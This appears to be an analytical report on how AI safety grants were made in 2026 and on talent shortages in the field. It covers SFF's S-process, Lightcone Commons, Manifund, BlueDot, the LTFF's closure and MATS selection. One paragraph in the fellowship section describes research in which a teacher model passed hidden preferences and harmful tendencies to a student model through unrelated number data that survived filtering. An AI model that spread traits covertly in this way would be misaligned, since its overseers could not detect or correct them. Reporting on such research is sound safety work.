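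By September, Alexander seemed less worried about funding for the obvious projects. In *Open Thread 451*, on his blog, he wrote that effective altruism had lots of institutional money and that billionaires had "most of the obvious things covered". He still saw gaps in funding for partisan organisations and political candidates, but they can't take certain kinds of institutional money, so more grantmakers at Coefficient wouldn't close those gaps.

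He also asked about SFF, which hires people like him part-time to evaluate applications and combines their judgements through its S-process. These evaluators look at applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if evaluating grants takes much more expertise than that, SFF may be doing harm and ought to stop.

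lukeprog replied that nearly all of SFF's grants respond to applications, whereas he wanted staff mainly for active grantmaking. He also knew things about some SFF grantees that made him doubtful, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have chosen differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, another SFF evaluator, confirms how little time they have. He wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he worked well beyond the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

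SFF and Coefficient could both be right if quick grants are worse than careful ones but still well worth making. But that leaves part of Alexander's objection unanswered, because it doesn't explain why Coefficient couldn't give its simpler applications to part-timers and leave its permanent staff to look for founders. Another commenter, David T, noted that funders in other fields routinely use outside reviewers, though he accepted that independent ones might be harder to find in AI.

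### Twenty-eight people per grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers at all. He took his estimate of 1,400 FTE in AI safety and assumed about 50 full-time grantmakers:

1,400 FTE ÷ 50 grantmakers = 28 FTE per grantmaker

If the average organisation has about ten people, a figure he got from Claude, each grantmaker would oversee roughly three organisations. He expected one person to manage many more, especially as many grants are renewals. The actual load should be even lighter, because people at AI companies or in government don't need grants.

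The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Hazell's range of 30 to 60 grantmakers gives between 23 and 47 FTE per grantmaker. cb, the Coefficient grantmaker, objected more fundamentally that the calculation should include people who could be working in AI safety if someone funded them. Drawing those people in is one of Coefficient's main aims. Abramovitch replied that some people would include nearly everyone alive, and he thought the ordinary ratio had to matter at some point. If the field had one grantmaker for every researcher, he argued, some grantmakers should obviously switch to research.

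The number of applications may be a better guide to the workload than either count of people, since rejected applicants take up evaluators' time but may never join the 1,400. The grantmaking.ai round drew about 18 applications for every grant it made. 80,000 Hours says a single call for proposals might bring in 500 applications. One person spending an hour on each would need more than 12 working weeks for a first reading. Abramovitch's ratio is not enough to conclude that the field has enough grantmakers. Using cb's alternative to conclude that it has too few would require knowing how many of those potential workers would be worth funding.

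Abramovitch also questioned where talented people should work. cb said that Coefficient found it harder to evaluate or create projects than to fund them. Abramovitch replied that this might mean money was plentiful and grantmakers should run projects themselves, since he suspected grantmakers were more talented than the average grantee. Buhl, who has done some work for an incubator, came to a similar view from experience. He wrote that founding one organisation yourself usually does more good than getting other people to found a couple, because it's hard to pass on a vision and the best candidates are often already doing something as good.

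Hazell argues for grantmaking by asking people to compare what they could start with a year and $10m to $30m with what they would produce in that year as a single researcher or policy specialist. Grantmaking may well come out ahead. But Hazell accepts that founding ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected, and that the choice may be close for someone who could do either at a senior level.

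### Lower standards or more staff

Buhl also asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring, since it seemed to him that its grantmakers spent a fair amount of time forming their own detailed views about each one. Hazell answered on 29 June that AI safety funders were already demanding less rigour than a year earlier, though he stressed that this was only his impression.

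Coefficient Giving confirmed part of it in September, when it said it had shortened its investigations. This partly matches Buhl's advice, though Coefficient may or may not have got the idea from him. It also kept trying to hire.

Nobody has shown how the faster process affects the quality of grants. Careful investigation ought to matter most where a project could do harm, and one commenter cited Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI as a decision that looks bad in hindsight. That case supports caution, but it also shows that a funder known for careful work can make a grant its critics think disastrous. 80,000 Hours adds that some proposals are still unfunded because other funders had good reasons to reject them. A new grantmaker who works quickly will come across many of these.

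### Why the posts stay empty

If one hire can move $30m, it's odd that Coefficient leaves any post unfilled. According to lukeprog, it extended the deadline for its spring 2026 round because too few people had applied. In June a rejected applicant posted an email in which Coefficient said it had received more than 1,500 applications. Both accounts can be true if few applicants were strong enough, but people who had spent hours applying were understandably annoyed.

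Alexander had understood from an earlier comment by Hazell that grantmakers needed six or more years of experience, and complained that the advertisements didn't say so. Hazell and lukeprog both said that this wasn't a general rule. Coefficient had hired several people, including Hazell, straight from university, and they had moved a great deal of money within 18 months. Another commenter, Jenna Parr, noted that the four people lukeprog named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Hazell and lukeprog both said that experienced staff who can manage the newcomers are scarcer.

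Robi Rahman asked why Coefficient didn't offer the job to the next person on the list. In reply, lukeprog said that it sometimes does, but that it won't hire anyone below its bar, partly because managers' time is scarce too. Rahman suggested hiring more managers. Hazell had given a better reason for caution in March. An employer can review a researcher's paper before releasing it, but a busy manager can't so easily check a grantmaker's judgement of a founder, and a mistake may cost millions. Even so, on lukeprog's own figures, a weaker recruit who moved half as much money as expected would still get $15m to projects a year sooner. He didn't explain why the risk of bad grants outweighs that benefit.

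Coefficient has since recruited Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and in September it said it was still hiring aggressively. It didn't say how many grantmakers it had gained from the spring round. Hazell's comparison of old staff lists suggests that its programme staff for catastrophic risks, including its biosecurity team, grew to 2–2.5 times their earlier number in the three years to the end of 2025. Its AI safety commitments have been growing much faster. Unless hiring sped up enormously, each grantmaker must be moving far more money than before. That weakens lukeprog's claim that an unfilled post leaves its money unspent, since colleagues can move some of it by making bigger grants and quicker decisions.

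Speed is harder to judge because Coefficient hasn't published an average assessment time. Kim wrote in July that assessments there regularly took months. Tsimerman's $10m took only 12 days, but a Fields medallist is not a typical applicant. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, did give applicants a timetable, with a first reply expected within four weeks and a final decision within eight.

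## How the newer grantmaking bodies allocate money

Coefficient and Astralis employ permanent grantmakers, and an applicant usually has to convince one of them before a proposal can advance. Other funders have very few such staff. Some rely on people with other jobs to judge proposals, and others make grants so small that a long investigation would cost more than it saved. If these arrangements work well, the field can distribute a lot more money without hiring many more full-time grantmakers.

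### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allocates money through the S-process. Several evaluators recommend grants separately, and the donor decides at the end how much money each evaluator gets to direct. SFF uses this process to avoid two problems that arise when a donor can't read every application. A foundation's staff may drift away from the donor's priorities, and a committee whose members have to agree will probably favour projects that none of them dislikes.

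S-Process is short for Simulation Process. As Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains, evaluators draw a curve for each application, called a marginal utility function, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. A group's first $100,000 might keep it alive, while the tenth $100,000 might add little. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves. The donor then draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each one direct another dollar. Software turns the curves into grants, which the donor can adjust before they are final. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz describes the spending step as everyone taking turns giving to the best opportunity left on their own curves.

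Suppose a donor lets two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each direct $200,000. A testing lab, an introductory course and a policy group have applied for grants. Ana and Ben score each successive $50,000 that an applicant might receive.

| Evaluator and applicant | 1st $50,000 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: lab | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana: course | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ana: policy group | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
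| Ben: lab | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben: course | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: policy group | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

They take turns spending $50,000, with Ana going first. Money from either of them moves an applicant along both evaluators' curves.

| Turn | Ana funds | Ben funds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lab, 1st $50,000 (10) | Policy group, 1st $50,000 (9) |
| 2 | Lab, 2nd (8) | Policy group, 2nd (6) |
| 3 | Course, 1st (6) | Policy group, 3rd (4) |
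| 4 | Course, 2nd (4) | Lab, 3rd (2) |

The lab and the policy group get $150,000 each, and the course gets $100,000. Ana thinks the policy group's second $50,000 would be nearly worthless, but she can't stop Ben from paying it. Ben can't get more money for his favourites by multiplying all his scores by ten, because each evaluator spends a separate budget.

Ben could still gain by waiting. He liked the lab too, and because Ana paid for its first $100,000, he was free to spend elsewhere. An evaluator who can guess a colleague's curves therefore has some reason to understate the value of an organisation they both favour.

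An honest mistake can also change the grants a lot. If Ben carelessly lets the policy group's curve fall to zero after the first $50,000, the same procedure gives the lab $200,000, the course $150,000 and the policy group $50,000. The policy group loses two-thirds of its grant, although Ben's opinion of it hasn't changed.

SFF's published results show how much evaluators can differ. SFF splits its evaluators into a Main Track, a Freedom Track concerned with concentrated power, and a Fairness Track concerned with people whom AI might leave worse off. In 2025 the Freedom Track evaluators directed $1,561,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, while the Main Track evaluators gave it $46,000 and the Fairness Track evaluators gave it nothing. A committee that needed consensus might well have turned MIRI down.

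### The 2026 main round and Speculation Grants

The 2026 main round produced recommendations for 115 grants totalling $63.13m, an average of about $549,000. SFF had estimated $2m to $4m for the Freedom Track, but its three evaluators directed $31.22m, almost half the total. The Main Track evaluators directed $13.49m and the Fairness Track evaluators $8.02m. The other $10.40m came from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averages all the evaluators' curves, weighting each person equally.

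Some of this money will go to other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the previous round at about $29m of $34.33m, followed by biosecurity at about $2.5m.

An SFF grant round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a group about to run out of money, so SFF also makes Speculation Grants between rounds. Manifund reports that about 40 people, called Speculators, each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give out. Together they have about $20m, up from $4m when the programme began. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the Speculators. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

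A Speculation Grant counts towards whatever amount the main round later recommends. In 2025 the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $235,000 this way, but the evaluators later recommended only $85,000. Such overpayments totalled $0.59m, while evaluators endorsed $6.15m of what Speculators had already paid out. The Speculators therefore look fairly reliable on the projects they approved.

But these figures can't show which projects the Speculators missed, because a Speculation Grant is also the normal way into the main round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications that evaluators assessed in past rounds had received one. Evaluators can add other applications directly but rarely do, so projects that all the Speculators turn down seldom get a second assessment.

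### Complaints from inside SFF

One of the 2026 evaluators described the work in *SFF is very suboptimal*, which they wrote before SFF announced its results. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each from 0 to 4, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. The evaluator thought they had read no application in full. Many other evaluators relied on AI summaries because the applications were long.

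The curves didn't always match people's opinions either. One experienced colleague's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with money beyond $1.7m. The colleague changed some of the curves after the evaluator objected. A commenter who thought they might be that colleague said the $1.7m limit made more sense in context, but agreed with the post's criticisms.

Matching pledges made the curves even harder to get right. Since 2025, applicants have been able to take part of their funding as a pledge to match outside donations, and the algorithm raised the scores of those who did. About $9.7m of the funding recommended that year was in matching pledges. The evaluator learned how the matching worked only at the very end, and suspected that most colleagues didn't understand it.

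Someone from Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's process, disputed parts of this account. They said evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could use the software to divide up the deeper investigations. They attributed the extra skimming to a rise in applications, from about 120 in 2025 to about 200, and said a shorter form would attract more careless applications. These points are reasonable but don't contradict the main complaint, because thirty hours spread over 50 applications is 36 minutes each, before any meetings.

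Even this critic thought the grants were moderately good, with probably more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. That may be acceptable for a process that takes so little of anyone's time.

SFC caused the more serious problem that year by misdescribing a panel's powers to evaluators. SFC claims the right to decline to handle a grant when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit, and in 2026 it asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. These opinions were only advisory, but according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC had wrongly told evaluators that the panel could veto grants. Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, took responsibility for the mistake.

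SFC refused some grants that evaluators had recommended. In a September update quoted by Manifund, Ashkie wrote that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI. Many donors would agree with that, but evaluators had spent unpaid time on proposals that SFC was never going to handle. The refusals also conflict with the S-process's main attraction, which is that one person's dislike can't block another person's grant.

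Some panel members may also be judging their competitors, because SFC chose organisations it had already recommended for funding or worked with, and at least three of the four named members received SFF recommendations in 2025. SFC gives evaluators the totals for and against a proposal but keeps each organisation's opinion private. That helps panel members speak freely, but evaluators can't tell whether opposition came from a rival.

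The donors can also change their minds after the results are public. On 3 October, three days after the announcement, SFF withdrew its recommendation for one researcher because of his public statements. He had already received a Speculation Grant.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka worked on the S-process software with SFC and others. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, and in July 2026 he opened a rival platform with his own version of the process. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, he offers it to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

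Evaluators on Lightcone Commons submit a funding order, a list of how they would spend money if they were the only donor in the round. Donors can submit one for projects, for evaluators or for both. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor has $1m and would give a lab up to $100,000, while another has $3m and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 into $25,000 and $75,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

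When donors split the cost of a grant, it matters less who goes first. But they still have a reason to understate their interest in a shared favourite, because a donor who ranks the lab lower may leave others to pay for it. Habryka's partial solution is to let donors see each other's rankings and respond to any changes before they commit. A donor who commits but doesn't pay within two months can't take part again.

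Several of Habryka's other changes address complaints about SFF. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant to get equal consideration, and the form has only four required sections. Evaluators can skip meetings and stick to subjects they know. Matching pledges get no special treatment, and the platform has no separate tracks. Nobody can veto another donor's grant. Habryka may refuse to send a grant through his nonprofit or company, but the donor can then pay it directly.

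The platform's staff still influence what evaluators read by rating every application from one to five stars before the evaluators see it. One commenter asked whether these ratings would steer money towards the staff's preferences. The ratings might well do so, since there are thousands of applications and evaluators don't have to read them all.

Donors pay 5% on top of each grant, so a $100,000 grant costs $105,000. Lightcone takes 3%, and the evaluator whose recommendation led to the grant gets 2%. Donors who give large amounts pay a lower rate. If the full 2% applied to $45m and 15 evaluators shared it equally, each would get $60,000. Paying evaluators ought to produce more careful work than SFF got from its evaluators, but their pay depends on how much money they attract, and the most persuasive evaluators may not be the best. New evaluators can expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours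 getting started, then 20 to 30 hours on each round.

For urgent cases, donors can give chosen "direct grantors" a budget to spend immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the grantor gets the $10,000 back. A grantor who backs projects that the evaluators then reject will run out of money. This limits bad grants but also gives direct grantors a reason to guess what evaluators will like.

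Mowshowitz, who has taken part in SFF four times and is now a Commons evaluator, calls the platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Habryka had promised recommendations by about 23 October. By 1 November the platform had published neither a list of grants nor a final total. It expected the total to be about $45m, compared with the $15m to $25m predicted in the launch post.

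The donors seem to have made their decisions. Manifold Markets, which runs prediction markets, announced that they had agreed to give it $275,000. The second round will close in mid-December, and Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds, with decisions taking two to three weeks on average.

### Regranting at Manifund

Manifund gives individual experts, called regrantors, their own budgets and lets each decide alone which projects to fund. The idea is that a working researcher will hear about a good small project before any foundation does, and can often judge it without much investigation. Regrantors either find projects themselves or choose from proposals on Manifund's site, which lists the amount of each grant and usually the reasons for it.

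Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants from 22 regrantors to 201 projects by mid-2026, worth $5.1m in total and about $15,400 on average. In the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, regrantors spent $2.0m of a $2.1m budget. They gave $100,000 towards a film about people gradually losing control to AI, and $500 for emergency travel to a conference.

Regrantors publish their reasons for making a grant, so outsiders can see what they knew. Few foundations publish this much. Neel Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of very advanced AI, and said he had asked it to apply. Ethan Perez added $100,000 because Forethought's work had changed his own research. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure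 and disclosed that she had worked with it.

The strength of regranting is that regrantors know the recipients and can judge their projects better, but its main danger is that this closeness may also make those projects harder to refuse. Publishing reasons for grants helps to expose favouritism, though it probably makes people less willing to write down doubts about a colleague. Some contributions on the list, including one of $30,000, have no reason beside them. The list also covers only funded projects, so readers can't see which ones regrantors turned down or why.

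Regrantors don't always decide as independently as the design suggests. Five of them funded Forethought in February 2026, and the following month four gave $10,000 each to Transluce, which works on public oversight of AI. They may have agreed that these were good projects, but they could also see who had already given, and an endorsement from someone well known may have influenced them.

The budgets are also small. When Apart Research sought urgent funding in June 2025, it raised $135,000 on Manifund, including $115,000 from regrantors, of which Richard Ngo gave $100,000. Without his grant, the remaining $35,000 would have made little difference. Manifund has started to offer more money through its Falcon Fund, led by Marcus Abramovitch. The fund has $500,000 for grants mostly of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within about a week. A later section covers Manifund's attempt to estimate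 what its grants achieved.

### Small grants from BlueDot and grantmaking.ai

A student who needs $2,000 for computing time can't wait five months for it, and a foundation could easily spend more than $2,000 of staff time deciding whether to fund it. BlueDot's Rapid Grants address both problems with a short application and a quick decision.

By 1 November, Manifund had counted 1,276 BlueDot grants worth $9.15m, of which 1,181 were Rapid Grants and 95 were Career Transition Grants. The career grants made up 7% of the number but 62% of the money. They take longer than Rapid Grants, with applications taking about 45 minutes and decisions about 12 days, which is still very fast for grants averaging $59,000. Both kinds also support biosecurity work, so the $9.15m isn't purely AI safety money.

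BlueDot made 27 grants worth about $12,000 in 2024 and 2025 combined. In the 17 days to 1 November 2026 it added 104 Rapid Grants worth $468,000, or about six a day. Its website lists two "Talent Investors" but nobody with a grants title. BlueDot plans to grow from 20 staff to about 50 over the next year, which may help, but at this pace its staff can't investigate a typical applicant in much depth.

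For a $3,000 grant, that is probably the right choice. Refusing a good applicant can do more harm than funding a few poor ones, and BlueDot can give more to those who do well. The argument is weaker for a career grant of $59,000, because the recipient may leave a job to take it. BlueDot's public list of Rapid Grants had 851 entries worth $2.09m, about 60% of the money in BlueDot's own total, so outsiders can't check the rest.

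Grantmaking.ai concentrated on screening applications for a single $1m pot, which Anton Makiievskyi supplied. It screened out 143 of the 581 applications and funded 33. It did not promise a second round, and in its August retrospective it said only that plans would take time to finalise. Unsuccessful applicants may still benefit from their work, because Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from the platform.

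### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small, early grants for years before these alternatives existed. It began in 2017 and made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35m. Its managers mostly worked on it part-time, alongside research or running organisations. The fund belonged to EA Funds, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which handled its legal and administrative work.

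In August 2026 one of the managers announced the LTFF's closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers had other work they thought mattered more, including Lightcone Commons, and other funders had started making the kinds of grants that few had made in 2017. Legally complex grants, such as those to individuals, also took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for CEA. The manager had begun to avoid applications that would be awkward for CEA, and thought its caution was reasonable but didn't want to keep working under it.

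The manager also doubted that "evaluator hours" were the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they may miss important ideas that aren't yet popular. This is why the LTFF relied on part-timers. But the manager admitted that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff, and the fund's record supports that. Its recorded giving fell by more than three-quarters in 2025, and it closed after more than a year in which it had largely stopped doing its job.

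About $2.8m of the remaining $3.7m was for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Because Habryka was also an LTFF manager, Lightcone waived its fees on that money. A commenter welcomed the waiver but said the bigger risk was bias in choosing recipients, many of whom would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding.

The other $0.9m went to the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), also at EA Funds. The main difference from its predecessor, the LTFF, is that Lowe Lundin runs it full-time, whereas the LTFF's managers worked part-time. TAIF also concentrates on AI, while the LTFF could in principle fund anything that might affect the long-term future. Like the LTFF, it takes applications from individuals and new groups at any time and makes grants of about the same size. It has promised quarterly public reports; the LTFF's last detailed account of its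 grants covered the period to March 2024.

EA Funds gave TAIF a new name because the LTFF's reputation rested on the judgement of particular people. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* takes the same view and says Giving What We Can won't rely on its evaluation of the LTFF when it considers TAIF. By 1 November no TAIF grants had appeared in the public database, and the first report wasn't due until the end of the year. The outgoing LTFF manager called the legal friction a matter of personal preference, not a problem TAIF inherits, and understood that EA Funds and CEA were working to reduce it.

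### Speed, depth and independence

The table compares the main routes. Each average is the total money divided by the number of grants, so a few large grants can raise it.

| Route | Size of grant | Time to a decision | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF main round | $549,000 on average | About five months from the deadline | 12 part-time evaluators, then the donors |
| SFF Speculation Grants | $10,000 to $520,000 among 2025 recipients | Varies; payment within about a month of approval | One of about 40 Speculators |
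| Lightcone Commons | Not yet published | Two months planned; 2–3 weeks hoped for | 15 part-time evaluators, then the donors |
| Manifund regranting | $15,400 on average | Often days | One regrantor |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | $3,000 on average | Five days on average | BlueDot |
| grantmaking.ai | $30,300 on average | Single round, closed in July 2026 | The platform's reviewers |
| TAIF | Mostly under $150,000 | Six to eight weeks, currently longer | Full-time head, with advisers |

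SFF's process takes five months but includes little investigation. Its 12 evaluators directed an average of $5.3m each. If each spent 100 hours, more than three times what SFF asked for, each directed about $53,000 an hour. A Coefficient grantmaker who directed lukeprog's $30m in a working year of 1,800 hours would direct about $17,000 an hour, and a BlueDot employee who spent 15 minutes on a $3,000 grant would direct $12,000 an hour. These estimates are rough and ignore the Speculators' earlier work, but small, quick grants may well get more attention per dollar than SFF's much larger ones.

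Most of SFF's delay therefore comes from waiting for other people to finish. Lightcone Commons could become much faster without its evaluators working less carefully. But monthly rounds would leave them less time to argue with one another, and that discussion is meant to make up for how little each can investigate alone.

Grant evaluators differ in how much they know about applicants beforehand. Regrantors often know the applicants already, which partly replaces investigation. SFF's evaluators change every year, and the 2026 critic complained that nobody follows a group from one round to the next or gives evaluators the information that professional grantmakers have. Evaluators may therefore not know that an applicant's last project went badly. Knowledge of applicants' past work is probably the biggest advantage of permanent staff.

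Some of the newer grantmakers share funders and evaluators, which makes their judgements less independent. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both SFF's main round and much of Lightcone Commons. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, evaluated for SFF in 2025 and then joined the Commons, where Lundin of TAIF is also an evaluator. Habryka runs the Commons and evaluates for it, and SFF recommended $1,311,000 for his own nonprofit in 2025. None of this is improper, and experienced evaluators are scarce. But an applicant who fails at SFF and tries the Commons may be judged by some of the same people, and a shared blind spot could lead both to reject the application.

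## The case that skilled people are the scarce resource

Even a funder that decides in five days has to find somebody worth funding. People in AI safety often complain of a talent shortage, but they mean different things by it. Some think too few people do research. Others think there are plenty of promising beginners but hardly anyone senior enough to supervise them. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, which both train people for the field, argued that generalists had become harder to find than researchers. It matters which shortage the field has, because a new fellowship for beginners would help with a shortage of researchers, worsen a shortage of supervisors and do almost nothing about a shortage of generalists.

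Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed the evidence she could find from roughly the previous three years. She warns that her review relies heavily on a few people who publish a lot, especially staff at MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient, and that she had been in the field for only four months.

### How a research fellowship works

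The usual path into technical research starts with an introductory course, often one of BlueDot's, which cover subjects such as AI governance and strategy for a world with very capable AI. People might then attend ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp for engineers, followed by a part-time project through SPAR, which Kairos runs, and finally a full-time fellowship with a mentor. MATS, in Berkeley and London, is the largest and best known of these fellowships.

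In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes and found that only 12% had done another fellowship first. The true figure is probably higher, because people tend to leave less selective programmes off their profiles.

Applicants to MATS describe their background, answer some questions and sit a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to run experiments on AI models then take further tests, which can include three to five hours of coding. People who get through apply to particular streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors may interview applicants or set them work before ranking the ones they want. A matching process combines these rankings with the applicants' own.

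In MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis that seems to come from its own staff, the figures for summer 2026 look like this:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
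| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did much of the early sorting in that round. It screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then graded the rest. For the experimental track, MATS combined the grades like this:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS also multiplied the research skills grade by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted. An applicant graded 8 on everything would finish with 8 if their experience was directly relevant and 6.4 if it was distant, so a career changer could lose a fifth of their score.

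Fellows in the winter 2027 cohort will get a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, along with housing, meals and help from a research manager. The programme lasts 12 weeks, and some fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months. Their mentors work at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, so fellows work closely with someone who may want to hire them or can recommend them to another employer.

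Anthropic also runs a fellowship. Anthropic describes one project in which fellows used a "teacher" model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student developed the same preference, though the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after the fellows filtered the data, but only when teacher and student shared a base model.

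According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's 2026 announcement, over 80% of the fellowship's first cohort produced papers and more than 40% joined the company full-time. If those figures are right, the fellowship is as much a long job trial as a training course. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people outside the usual hiring routes, repeats an estimate that Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants to the fellowship.

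### Researchers

The best evidence for a shortage of researchers is that newly trained ones seem to find work. MATS reported in 2026 that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. It later put the share at 75% on its website for everyone who finished before 2026. The later figure includes more recent graduates, some of whom may still have been looking for jobs, so the drop needn't mean the job market got worse.

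Clay's figure across his nine programmes was also about 80%, but he judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and people who leave the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. He found that 11% went on to do another fellowship. They may have needed more training, or they may not have found a job. He also estimated that about 30 of the 647 worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, where their work might not make AI any safer.

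The number of people in training makes a general shortage harder to believe. Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026. Kairos and Constellation had published the same range in April, so these may be the same estimate. Abramovitch put the whole field at about 1,400 FTE in May. If three-quarters of 2,000 fellows stayed, 1,500 people would join in a year and the field would more than double. The real inflow must be smaller, since some fellows attend two programmes and others go back to university, but organisations would struggle to absorb even half that number.

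Zurek also wrote that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which makes them more selective than Ivy League universities. She based this on her own research, which was not yet published, so readers couldn't see which programmes she had counted. cleverhack cites a range of 3–10% for selective full-time programmes and about 20% for part-time remote ones. The rate also depends on which applicants are counted. For summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of those who entered the first stage but about 7% of those who completed every stage.

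Low acceptance rates also exaggerate the competition when the same people apply to many programmes. If 4,000 people each applied to ten of 20 fellowships, and each fellowship had 50 places, a fellowship would get 2,000 applications on average and accept 2.5% of them, but there would be places for a quarter of the applicants. Many people do apply repeatedly. In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants said they had applied in an earlier round.

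More strangely, Zurek found that many programmes end up with fewer fellows than they have room for. Most of the rejected applicants may not have been good enough, but programmes also find it hard to tell who is. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares three cohorts' applications with their mentors' later ratings. Information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. (In the accompanying text, the figure is less than 25% for every cohort, which is wrong for two of them.) The samples had only 55 to 67 fellows each. All of these fellows had already passed selection, so applications may be better at distinguishing them from the weakest applicants.

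MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes 14 applicants who failed the central scoring in summer 2026 but had trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs a separate selection process. Streams still ranked eight of them (57%), mostly through his process. The sample is small, and one mentor's preferences may explain most of the result, but Nanda had seen the applicants' work, while the central scoring used only their applications.

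People also disagree about what makes a good researcher. A critic who hires for Lightcone said the typical MATS fellow had got worse as cohorts grew, and that half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. A defender of the programme said the second claim was wrong and pointed to rising mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements. The defender agreed that more mentors now wanted people who were good at running experiments, but saw this as an improvement. If the critic is right, the field could have plenty of capable experimenters and still be short of people who think hard about what would make advanced AI safe.

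A shortage of skilled people is more plausible in policy, though there is less information about it. Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance work and guessed that they train a few hundred people a year. At least a few of the fellowships left places empty. Some government jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and most work on American policy requires living in or near Washington. Employers want experienced political operators and people who understand both AI and government, and neither can easily be trained in a few months.

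### Supervisors

A fellow who finishes a programme still needs an employer. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they needed. He heard that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise beginners. Even if an organisation had money for more salaries, each senior researcher could supervise only so many people before the quality of the work fell.

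This shortage makes employers extremely selective. If nobody has time to train a new colleague, the organisation has to hire someone who can choose problems and work alone from the start. It can also tolerate few hiring mistakes, so it trusts people its staff have worked with or a known researcher recommends. References from professors are not much use because, as one interviewee complained, professors all say their students are brilliant. A fellowship helps by letting a mentor watch someone for three months, although some employers found even that too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently.

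Teichman presented these as impressions from interviews, not measurements. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and he spoke to fewer people about governance. Some larger organisations had spare capacity to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal limits on staff numbers. MATS has an interest in finding that fellowships are valuable, but its findings are partly inconvenient for it because they imply that training many more beginners won't help much until somebody has time to employ them.

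MATS's own experience complicates this case, because the programme had enough people willing to supervise but too few places for fellows. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 would-be mentors together asked for 223 fellows, and MATS expected to take only 80. By winter 2026 it was accepting 27% of mentor applicants.

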